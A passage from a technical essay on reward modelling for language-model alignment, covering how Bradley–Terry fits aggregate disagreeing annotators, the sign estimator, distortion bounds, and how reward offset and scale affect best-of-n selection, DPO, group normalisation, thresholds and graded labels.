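Borda count also depends on which responses people compare. In another of their examples, one type of annotator gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes the fit's top-ranked response from the second to the first, even with unlimited labels. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in survey data. They estimated rewards for three political groups from 5,101 answers about buying an electric car, and a moderate shift in the mix of alternatives changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

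The fit behaves like a voting rule, so annotators can gain by voting strategically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence the reward model may have a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by marking down a strong rival to their favourite.

### When the majority and the average disagree

Aouad and colleagues describe two types of annotator who compare an option with an alternative worth 0. Suppose that 70% value the option at 1 and 30% value it at −4. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so on average people would be better off without it. But the option wins

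0.7 σ(1) + 0.3 σ(−4) = 0.512 + 0.005 ≈ 52%

of comparisons, and the logistic fit gives it a reward of +0.07. The opponents' strong dislike hardly shows, because someone who values the option at −4 already rejects it 98% of the time and can't reject it much more often. The average and the fitted reward have opposite signs whenever the first type makes up between 68% and 80% of the population.

No method can distinguish this population from one in which everyone values the option at 0.07 using only anonymous choices on this pair, because both populations would produce the same labels. The error therefore does not come from the logistic loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where this matters. A college-admissions chatbot learns from users who mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to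 say less about the grant, which helps most users a little and harms poorer students a great deal.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) extends the problem to all pairs at once. In one version of its construction, about 5% of annotators give one special response a reward of 5 and every other response 0. The other 95% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. With these proportions, each label is equally likely to favor either response in a pair, even though the special response has an average reward of 0.24 and the others 0.10. If every annotator gives only one label, a method can find the special response only by guessing.

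They measure the damage by distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward a method achieves, in the worst case. If each annotator's rewards lie between 0 and M, in units of noise, then with many responses and one label per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(M/2) (1 + e^(−M)) / (1 − e^(−M))

The lower bound on distortion is 1.08 for M = 1, 2.5 for M = 5 and 5 for M = 10. Choosing the response with the highest Bradley–Terry reward can do worse, with a distortion of about M or more when M is large. Nash learning from human feedback matches the lower bound. It looks for a model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other allowed model, without fitting a reward.

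The gap widens when developers keep the trained model close to its original behaviour. Suppose that nearly everyone gives responses a, b and c rewards of 1, 0 and 10, while 2 people in 10,000 give 10 to b and 0 to the others. If almost all comparisons are against c, b wins slightly more often than a, because b's few supporters give it more wins than a gets from noisy labels. The fit therefore ranks b above a, although a's average reward is about 1 and b's is 0.002. This does no harm if the model can produce c, but if staying close to its original behaviour rules c out, training pushes the model towards b. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with M.

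These worst cases don't show how far real populations fall short. A ratio of rewards also requires a meaningful zero, which the framework assumes and comparisons can't provide.

### Counting agreements

To recover the average from anonymous labels, one has to restrict how annotators may differ. Aouad and colleagues do this with the sign estimator, which picks the direction that agrees with the most labels:

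ŵ = the vector of length 1 that maximises Σ y sign(w · x)

Here y is +1 if the label marks the first response as preferred and −1 otherwise. A label counts the same whether the vector scores the chosen response slightly or much higher than the other, so the fit doesn't have to match any probabilities.

Their assumption is symmetry. For every annotator with the vector w̄ + e, there must be an equally common annotator with w̄ − e. Take a pair whose average margin is m, and let the two annotators' margins be m + e and m − e (e is now a number). Together they favour the first response more than half the time if

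σ(m + e) + σ(m − e) > 1

Since 1 − σ(m − e) = σ(e − m), this is the same as σ(m + e) > σ(e − m), which holds exactly when m is positive. The majority therefore prefers the response with the higher average reward in every pair. Because w̄ ranks every pair as the majority does, no vector can agree with more labels. If the features vary continuously and cover every direction around zero, vectors pointing in any other direction agree with fewer labels.

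Two equally common types of annotator are always symmetric about their average. In the running example with (2, 0) and (0, 6), the sign estimator therefore converges to the direction of (1, 3), while the pooled logistic fit is 20 degrees off. Randomly flipping labels at a constant rate below one half doesn't change the direction the sign estimator converges to, because the majority preference for each pair stays the same.

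In the two-type example, the sign estimator fails just as the logistic fit does. It ranks the option above the alternative because the option wins 52% of its comparisons, even though the average annotator value is −0.5. Symmetry would make the average equal to the median, but the median annotator in this example values the option at 1. The symmetry assumption excludes any pair on which an intense minority outweighs a mild majority, which is where choosing the average over the majority matters most. Farias (2026) calls the assumption "relatively mild" in the talk abstract *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity*. That seems fair for tastes that scatter around a common centre, but not for needs concentrated in a small group, such as the students who rely on the Pell Grant.

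Farias also describes the method as repurposing the maximum score estimator, which the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1975. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) writes Manski's estimator in the same form as the formula above. Each choice is the sign of w · x plus an error, and the error may depend on x in any way as long as its median is zero for every x. Disagreement between annotators fits this description if their deviations from the average are symmetric. An annotator's deviation e adds e · x to the margin, and this term grows with the feature difference but keeps a median of zero. According to *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019), Manski proved in 1985 that the choices determine the direction of w if at least one feature varies continuously over a wide enough range.

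The price is slower learning. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard showed in 1990 that the error of the maximum score estimator shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, as *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020) recounts. Aouad and colleagues prove a bound on the angle error for preference data that shrinks roughly as

θ ≈ (d/n)^(1/3)

compared with (d/n)^(1/2) for a logistic fit whose model is right. A rough argument explains the exponent. Tilting the vector by a small angle θ changes its ranking of a share of pairs proportional to θ. These pairs are close to even, with a majority that is also proportional to θ, so the tilt costs only about θ² in expected agreement. Chance variation in the agreement count is about √(θd/n), and the two are equal when θ is about (d/n)^(1/3). Halving the error takes eight times as many labels instead of four. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1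 needs 1,000 labels per feature instead of 100.

The estimator is also hard to compute. The agreement count is flat almost everywhere and jumps when the vector crosses a pair's boundary, so gradient descent can't maximize it, and finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in general. Replacing the count with a convex loss such as the logistic would bring back the original error. Aouad and colleagues instead replace the sign with a smooth S-shaped curve and make it steeper during training. This amounts to the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues used against random flips, and training can likewise stop at a poor solution.

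### A test on simulated people

Nobody knows the true average reward of a real population, so Aouad and colleagues simulated a population. They selected 200 "digital twins", which are survey profiles of real Americans who had each answered about 500 questions. They gave each profile to GPT-4o-mini and recorded the probability that it preferred one response to another, using 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a linear reward with 2,880 features to each profile's probabilities and treated the average of the 200 resulting vectors as the truth. Finally, they drew noisy labels from randomly chosen profiles and fitted one vector to the pooled labels.

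The logistic fit had an angle error of 63 degrees and ranked 11.6% of the pairs differently from the average vector. The sign estimator reduced these figures to about 41 degrees and 8.2%. An error of 41 degrees can change the ranking of so few pairs because the pairs vary much more in some directions than in others.

The sign estimator clearly has lower error, but disagreement between personas may not account for most of the logistic fit's error. When Aouad and colleagues made the personas' vectors about 3.5 times as spread out, the logistic fit's error rose only from 63 to 74 degrees, and the sign estimator's from about 42 to 50. If disagreement were the main cause, the larger spread would probably have increased the error more. With 2,880 features, sampling error is another likely cause. Training could also contribute. The two methods used learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.01, and a fit that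 has not moved far from its starting point stays close to the averaging direction. A run with 200 identical personas would show how much error remains without disagreement.

With simulated annotators, the target is known, so the experiment can measure the angle error. It also tests the sign estimator on vectors that nobody constructed to be symmetric. But one language model produced all the preferences, and its personas may not differ from each other in the way that people do. For a typical pair, two personas' choice probabilities differed by only 10 percentage points. Language models can predict the survey respondents' answers to held-out questions about 88% of the time, but that doesn't establish that they can predict which chatbot response a particular person would like. Each persona's labels also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with equal noise for all personas.

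Aouad and colleagues also report that the sign estimator predicts preferences better than the standard method on real human-feedback datasets. This is evidence of accuracy, but it does not show whether the estimator finds the average, because a rule can predict most people's choices and still override a minority with more at stake.

### Knowing who gave which label

Most preference datasets could record an annotator number with each label. With enough labels per person, developers could fit each annotator's vector separately and average the results, which would give the right answer in the two-type example. But each fit needs many more labels than there are features, and few annotators would provide tens of thousands of labels.

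Grouping similar annotators reduces the requirement. In the digital-twin experiment, an algorithm that sorted annotators into two groups and fitted a separate vector to each did better than a single pooled logistic fit. Three or five groups did worse than two, possibly because each group had fewer labels. The sign estimator did better than all of these methods without using annotator identities. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead fits individual rewards that share structure across users.

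Collecting two labels per person can reveal that annotators differ. If the annotators in the two-type example each judged the option twice, independently, their two answers would agree 71% of the time. If everyone valued it at 0.07, the overall win rate would be the same, but the two answers would agree only 50% of the time. Shirali and colleagues use second labels of this kind to correct direct preference optimisation for disagreement. The correction is approximate because two labels per person do not determine the whole distribution of rewards.

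With a label from every type on every pair, they obtain an exact method, which keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Multiplying the types' choice probabilities shows why this works:

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the types' margins)

Suppose two equally common types have margins of 1 and −4. Both choose the option 1.3% of the time and both reject it 26.4% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies is −3, the sum of the margins. But 72% of the labels go unused, and unanimity becomes rarer with more types. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this direct kind can use the remaining data and still converge to the right answer. Their alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which requires more training and storage.

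We can also learn more from a single question by offering three responses, and Chidambaram and colleagues argue that three-way preferences are necessary when the annotators' types are unobserved. In the population where every pair splits evenly, if annotators pick the best of three according to the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the special response wins 34.4% of the time and the other two win 32.8% each. With enough labels, this small difference identifies the special response, which no number of anonymous pairwise labels could do.

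Echenique and colleagues avoid the need for annotator identities by recording how long each choice takes. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the better response, and the person chooses when the walk reaches one of two boundaries. The drift equals the person's margin. The choices alone follow Bradley–Terry, but the times add information because stronger preferences produce faster choices. In the two-type example, the annotators who value the option at −4 would take about half as long as the others to decide.

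The method multiplies each choice (+1 or −1) by a weight that depends on its response time. Echenique and colleagues find the weights that make the expected product equal the margin. Unlike a choice probability, the expected product does not flatten out for strong preferences, so its average over annotators is the average margin, and an ordinary linear regression on x recovers w̄. This works even if each annotator makes only one choice, and it doesn't require symmetry. In simulations and on a dataset of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, the method's error kept falling as data accumulated, while that of a fit to choices alone levelled off.

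The basic method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning they require the same amount of evidence before choosing. If this assumption is false, cautious people who deliberate longer will appear to have weak preferences. Reading time is another obstacle for chatbot responses, because it can easily exceed the time spent deciding. Standard datasets also do not record response times.

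## Using a reward of unknown scale and offset, and measuring what is missing

A reward model fitted to comparisons has an arbitrary offset on each prompt and a scale set by the annotators' noise. Neither matters for some uses, but in others a wrong offset or scale changes the decision even when the direction of the reward vector is exactly right.

### Best-of-n selection and penalised training

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n responses to a prompt. If r(A) is larger than r(B), then c r(A) + b is larger than c r(B) + b for any positive c and any b, so the selected response stays the same. Both c and b can even differ between prompts, because selection only compares responses to the same prompt.

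Training a language model against the reward takes a little more work to analyse, because it usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training. For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability of response y under the trained model and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − κ Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

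where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models and κ is the strength of the penalty. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−κ Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/κ)) )

The denominators do not add up to 1, so let Z be their sum and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/κ) / Z

The objective now equals κ log Z − κ KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

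Adding a constant b to every reward for the prompt multiplies each exponential and Z by exp(b/κ), so the factor cancels and π* stays the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization* for any offset that depends only on the prompt. The offset also makes no difference when training a network that cannot reach π* exactly, because it adds the same amount to the objective for every policy the network can represent.

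The scale affects π* only through the ratio r/κ, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty κ. Suppose the reference model gives a flawed answer 90% of the time and an answer that is one unit more correct 10% of the time. Under the hidden vector (1, 3), the better answer has a margin of 3. With κ = 1, training multiplies its odds by e³ ≈ 20, which raises its probability to 69%. If the hurried annotators from earlier had supplied the labels, the fitted margin would be 1.5 and the probability would reach only 33%. With 20% of the labels flipped, the Gaussian fit of (0.32, 0.97) would raise the probability to only 23%. Noisier labels therefore act like a stronger penalty. Lowering κ to 0.5 restores the 69% in the hurried case, and lowering it to about 0.32 restores it in the flipped case.

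Developers who try several values of κ and judge the resulting models compensate for the unknown scale without measuring it. But the value they choose suits only that reward model. If they refit the reward to more careful labels and keep the old κ, the language model will move further from the reference than before. They can avoid this by setting a limit on the divergence from the reference and maximising the reward within it, because the reward's scale then has no effect on the result.

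### How direct preference optimisation uses the cancellation

Direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model because the offset cancels. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

r(y) = κ log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + κ log Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute for a language model. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the margin, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

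P(A beats B) = σ( κ log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − κ log(π*(B)/π_ref(B)) )

Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the logistic loss and adjust them directly. In the example above, the better answer's probability rises from 10% to 69%, a log-ratio of 1.93, and the flawed answer's falls from 90% to 31%, a log-ratio of −1.07. The difference between the two log-ratios is the margin of 3.

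The values 1.93 and −1.07 are themselves rewards, with an offset that makes the average of exp(r/κ) over the reference model's responses equal to 1. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model can be put in this form by adding a constant for each prompt. The constant depends on what the reference model tends to produce as well as on how good the responses are, so these rewards can put answers to different prompts in the wrong order, as in Rawat's engine example.

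### What normalising within a group removes

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, train language models with group relative policy optimisation. This method samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and replaces each score with

(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 become 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Adding 100 to all four scores, or multiplying them by ten, gives the same values, so neither the offset nor the scale affects the result.

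Scores of 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0 also give the same result, so the normalisation discards a difference in scale that comparisons can measure. If annotators are equally noisy on both prompts, their labels show that the responses in the first group differ a hundred times as much as those in the second. After normalisation, both groups have an equally strong effect on the language model. Dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation is also equivalent to multiplying the penalty for that prompt by that standard deviation, so the penalty is weakest, relative to the reward, on the prompts where the choice of response matters least.

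### How the scale affects the speed of training

Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by a positive constant c leaves the best model unchanged but multiplies every gradient by c. With a very small, fixed learning rate, training therefore reaches the same point c times as fast.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study speed through the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the language model's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two such responses. For a linear reward this is ½ wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance of the feature differences between responses that the model itself produces. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

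(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

The result covers the true reward as well as the fitted one. When the responses a model is likely to give all have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero. The main step of the proof shows that the gradient then cannot grow quickly either. The constant in the bound depends on the penalty, the length of the responses and the network.

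Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the reward vector from (1, 3) to (0.32, 0.97), which divides the variance by about ten and roughly doubles this minimum time. Multiplying the scores by a constant would undo both effects. Razin and colleagues normalise rewards in their experiments so that differences in scale do not explain the results.

Normalisation does not remove every difference in training speed. Suppose a language model nearly always gives one of two responses, which a reward model scores 0.51 and 0.50, and very rarely gives a third, scored −1. The reward model can rank all three correctly and still provide almost no gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while a much less accurate one raises the true reward faster. They also prove that the best reward model depends on the language model being trained. In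 experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a substitute reward with higher variance sometimes led to better results than the true reward.

A linear reward with the right direction equals the true reward up to scale and offset, so after normalisation, training with it is no slower than training with the true reward. Training may still be slow if the reward's variance is low. This happens when a model's responses differ mostly in style but people care mostly about correctness, because Σ is then small along w.

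### Adding two rewards

Developers sometimes fit a separate reward model for each quality and add up the scores. Each model's scale depends on its own annotators' noise, so the scores are in different units.

Suppose one group of annotators judges only clarity and another only correctness, and the fitted vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 3). Their sum is the hidden vector (1, 3). Response A is two units clearer than B, and B is one unit more correct than A, so B is better by 3 − 2 = 1. The table shows the effect of changing only the noise in the correctness labels.

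| Correctness labels | Total score of A | Total score of B | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | B |
| Twice the noise | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | A |
| Original noise, 20% flipped | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1.22 = 1.22 | A |

In every row, each model ranks responses perfectly on its own quality. But with twice the noise, the sum points along (1, 1.5), which is 15 degrees from the true direction, because an error in the scale of one reward changes the direction of the sum. The offsets don't affect how the sum ranks responses to a prompt, because all those responses share them.

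Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation does not solve the problem. If responses vary equally in clarity and correctness, it gives the two qualities equal weight, and (1, 1) is 27 degrees from the hidden vector. The developer needs data on how people trade one quality against the other. Under the hidden vector, annotators who consider both qualities split evenly when one response is three units clearer and the other is one unit more correct. If the models score those advantages at 3 and 1.5, the developer should double the correctness scores so that the advantages cancel. Random flips and a change to another symmetric link function both leave the point of even split unchanged, so this correction is more robust than the fitted scales.

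### Thresholds and comparisons between prompts

Setting an acceptance threshold requires knowing the reward's offset and scale. If a chatbot shows only responses that score above 2, adding 100 to every score could let every response through, and halving every score would block responses that previously scored between 2 and 4. Neither change would affect the fit to the comparisons.

A developer can restate the rule in terms of differences by choosing a reference response for each prompt and accepting only responses that would beat it at least 90% of the time. The offset then cancels, and a response needs a margin of at least log 9 ≈ 2.2 over the reference. The rule still depends on noise, because if annotators are twice as noisy, the true margin must be twice as large for them to choose the better response 90% of the time. The rule is also only as strict as the reference, so when every answer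 to a vague request is poor, it may accept one of them.

Pooling scores from many prompts causes the same problem, for example when someone keeps the top tenth of all responses as training data. If the arbitrary offset is 5 points higher on one prompt than on the others, most of the selected responses may come from that prompt.

### Weighing a gain against a risk

Kaufmann and colleagues describe a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is consistently mediocre. The right choice depends on how much better the good outcome is than the mediocre one, and how much worse the catastrophe is. A ranking of the outcomes does not include the sizes of these differences.

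Suppose the good outcome is 1 unit better than the mediocre one and has a 90% probability, while the bad outcome is 10 units worse than the mediocre one and has a 10% probability. The expected change from taking the risk is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the safe action is slightly better. People prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one in 73% of comparisons, and the mediocre outcome to the bad one in 99.995%. The table shows what a developer would infer from unlimited comparisons of these two pairs.

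| Labels and link function | Gain | Loss | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips, logistic | 1.00 | 10.0 | −0.10 |
| No flips, cumulative normal | 0.62 | 3.9 | +0.16 |
| 20% flips ignored, logistic | 0.57 | 1.39 | +0.37 |

In the last two rows the developer takes the risk because the estimated ratio of the loss to the gain is wrong. An error in the overall scale could not cause this, since multiplying the gain and the loss by the same positive number doesn't change whether the risk looks worth taking. The ratio depends on the shape of the link function at win rates very close to 1. Flipped labels compress large differences the most, so they make catastrophes look mild. Even with the right link function and no flips, the estimate of the loss depends on upsets that occur about once in 22,000 comparisons.

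The scale of the reward matters when reward has to be weighed against something measured in another unit, such as time. If a person could check the answer in ten minutes, the developer has to decide whether avoiding a loss of 1.5, in units of annotator noise, is worth ten minutes, and the comparisons don't determine how many minutes one of those units is worth.

### Centring is a convention

A developer who needs definite scores can choose where to put zero. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work often shifted rewards to average zero on each prompt. This keeps the scores in a convenient range, but a score of zero doesn't indicate any particular level of quality.

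Fan and colleagues centre scores during training by adding a penalty on the squares of the scores. For one chosen and one rejected response, with scores s and s′, the penalty splits into two parts:

s² + s′² = ½(s + s′)² + ½(s − s′)²

The first part concerns the level of the scores, and a model that can set each prompt's offset freely can make it zero without affecting the fit to the labels. The second part is half the squared margin, so the penalty also shrinks margins that the labels determine. With Gaussian feature differences, this shortens the reward vector without turning it, by Stein's identity. But with the earlier one-feature pairs, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 changes the fit from (1, 3) to (0.95, 2.54), which turns it by about 2 degrees.

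Fan and colleagues trained reward models on mathematical web text instead of human labels, treating a passage's real continuation as the chosen response and continuations of other passages as rejected ones. They then used the models to pick from up to 32 candidate answers to each school mathematics problem. Compared with the reward model before training, the best accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points with the penalty and by 2.8 points without it. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked with few candidates and eventually fell below random selection as more were added.

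Shifting or rescaling the scores cannot change which candidate wins, so this improvement must have come from a change in the ranking. Fan and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents spurious high scores, which would be consistent with its weight on large values. The penalty seems to have worked as regularisation, and its success is not evidence that it made a score of zero meaningful.

### Two quality thresholds

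To give the offset a meaning, developers need labels on single responses. Fang and colleagues propose asking whether a response reaches a lower quality threshold, such as "acceptable", and whether it reaches a higher one, such as "good". In their Gaussian reward model, a response with mean r and spread s passes a threshold t with probability Φ((r − t)/s). Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the observed pass rates for thresholds t₁ and t₂. Then

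s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁

For example, the thresholds might be 0 and 2. If 84% of judgments rate a response at least acceptable and 50% rate it good, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the spread is 2 and the mean reward is 2. Pass rates of 98% and 84% would give the same spread and a mean of 4.

Two thresholds therefore fix both the offset and the scale, with the distance between "acceptable" and "good" setting the unit. Calling the thresholds 0 and 2 is still a convention, but a score above 2 now means that most judgments of the response would be "good" on any prompt, which is what an acceptance rule needs. The identification proof uses only the threshold labels, though comparisons make the estimates more precise. Extra comparisons cannot fully replace threshold labels, because the error bound that Fang and colleagues prove contains a separate term for the number of threshold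 labels.

The method assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the thresholds are the same across prompts and raters. If people grade hard prompts more leniently, each prompt again has its own offset. Differences in strictness between raters cause a similar problem, which is one reason for collecting comparisons. If the thresholds are very close together, the second label adds little to the first, and if they are extreme, nearly every response gets the same label.

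Fang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they knew each response's mean and spread. They used 10,000 training examples and 20 random seeds. The model with threshold labels recovered both quantities, whereas a Gaussian model trained only on comparisons did not. The advantage of threshold labels shrank as more of them were corrupted, but the model that used them still did better when 40% were wrong.

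They had no human threshold labels for real data, so they derived labels from the scores of another reward model or of DeepSeek language models, setting the thresholds at fixed quantiles of those scores. On one dataset, this raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 73% for the Gaussian model without thresholds to between 78% and 82%. The improvement may come largely from the information about quality in the stronger models' scores. It does not show that the offset is right, since accuracy within prompts does not depend on it. If the reward model that supplied the scores was itself fitted to comparisons, its arbitrary offsets carry over into the new labels.

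### "Slightly better" and "significantly better"

Graded comparisons provide different information. In the ordinal model of Afsharrad and colleagues, an annotator perceives the margin plus logistic noise and reports the level whose interval contains the result. Fitting estimates the interval boundaries together with the reward. The labels still depend only on the margin, so they cannot identify the offset.

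They do provide a unit for the scale, namely the margin at which annotators start to use a given phrase. Suppose annotators say "significantly better" when the perceived margin exceeds 2. The table applies this threshold to a response that is one unit more correct than the other response, ignoring ties.

| Annotators | Choose the more correct response | Call it significantly better |
|---|---|---|
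| Original group | 95% | 73% |
| Same rewards, twice the noise | 82% | 62% |
| Half the rewards, same noise | 82% | 38% |

Graded labels can distinguish the hurried group in the second row from the less concerned group in the third if both groups use "significantly better" for the same difference in reward. If the less concerned group used the phrase for any margin above 1, its labels would match the hurried group's exactly. Graded labels measure the ratio of the margin to the boundary at which a group starts using the phrase, so the comparison between groups depends on how closely their boundaries match.

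Training does not always produce a definite scale either. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training example in the right interval, multiplying the rewards and the boundaries by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. In their experiments, both kept growing until the researchers added a penalty on the squares of the boundaries. The penalty keeps both finite, so the size of the rewards depends partly on the penalty strength the developer picks.

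On 448 held-out comparisons graded on seven levels, the model predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also froze three reward models trained with simpler uses of the grades and fitted boundaries to their margins. The best results for these models were 16% for the exact level and 49% for within one level. Margins from a model not trained to match the boundaries are evidently a poor guide to how strongly people will say they prefer a response.

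They also report that the average margin of a wrongly ranked pair on RewardBench was 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.50 for the ordinal model, which they describe as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. Some or all of this reduction may be a change of scale, because the two models have different units and the penalty on the boundaries also holds down the ordinal model's rewards. Dividing each figure by the same model's average margin would remove this effect. The number of errors, which fell from 433 to 282, does not depend on scale.

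### Inferring strength from response times or agreement

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, doesn't ask people to grade their preferences. It uses a signal of preference strength that the developer already has, such as how quickly someone answered or how many annotators agreed. It assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, a stronger signal means a larger reward difference. Grouping the comparisons by annotator, for instance, prevents a slow reader's answers from looking like weak preferences.

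Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds a dummy entry with a strength of zero at the end. It then fits the reward so that this order is probable. The probability that comparison i comes first among those not yet placed is

exp(mᵢ) / Σ exp(mⱼ)

where mᵢ is the margin of the preferred response in comparison i and the sum covers all entries that are left. With a single comparison the formula becomes exp(m) / (exp(m) + 1) = σ(m), and the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

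Knowing the order of the differences can determine the reward up to an offset and a scale, so it can help determine the ratio of a loss to a gain. If ten steps, each as large as the step from mediocre to good, lead from mediocre down to bad, then the loss is ten times the gain. This method needs enough intermediate outcomes to fill the gap and a signal that rises with the reward difference, but it doesn't need the logistic curve to be right at win rates of 99.995%.

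In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank used 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry fit. The sizes of its predicted reward differences also correlated better with the true sizes. The advantage was largest when the response times contained no noise, and it persisted when groups differed randomly in speed.

Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses with four annotators per pair. Real response times did not help, perhaps because the annotators were also filling in other fields while being timed. Using the annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points.

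Nobody knows the true reward differences in real data, so this last gain shows better rankings but not necessarily better estimates of those differences. Agreement among four people is also only a rough win rate, so using it to measure preference strength again assumes that annotators are equally noisy on every pair.
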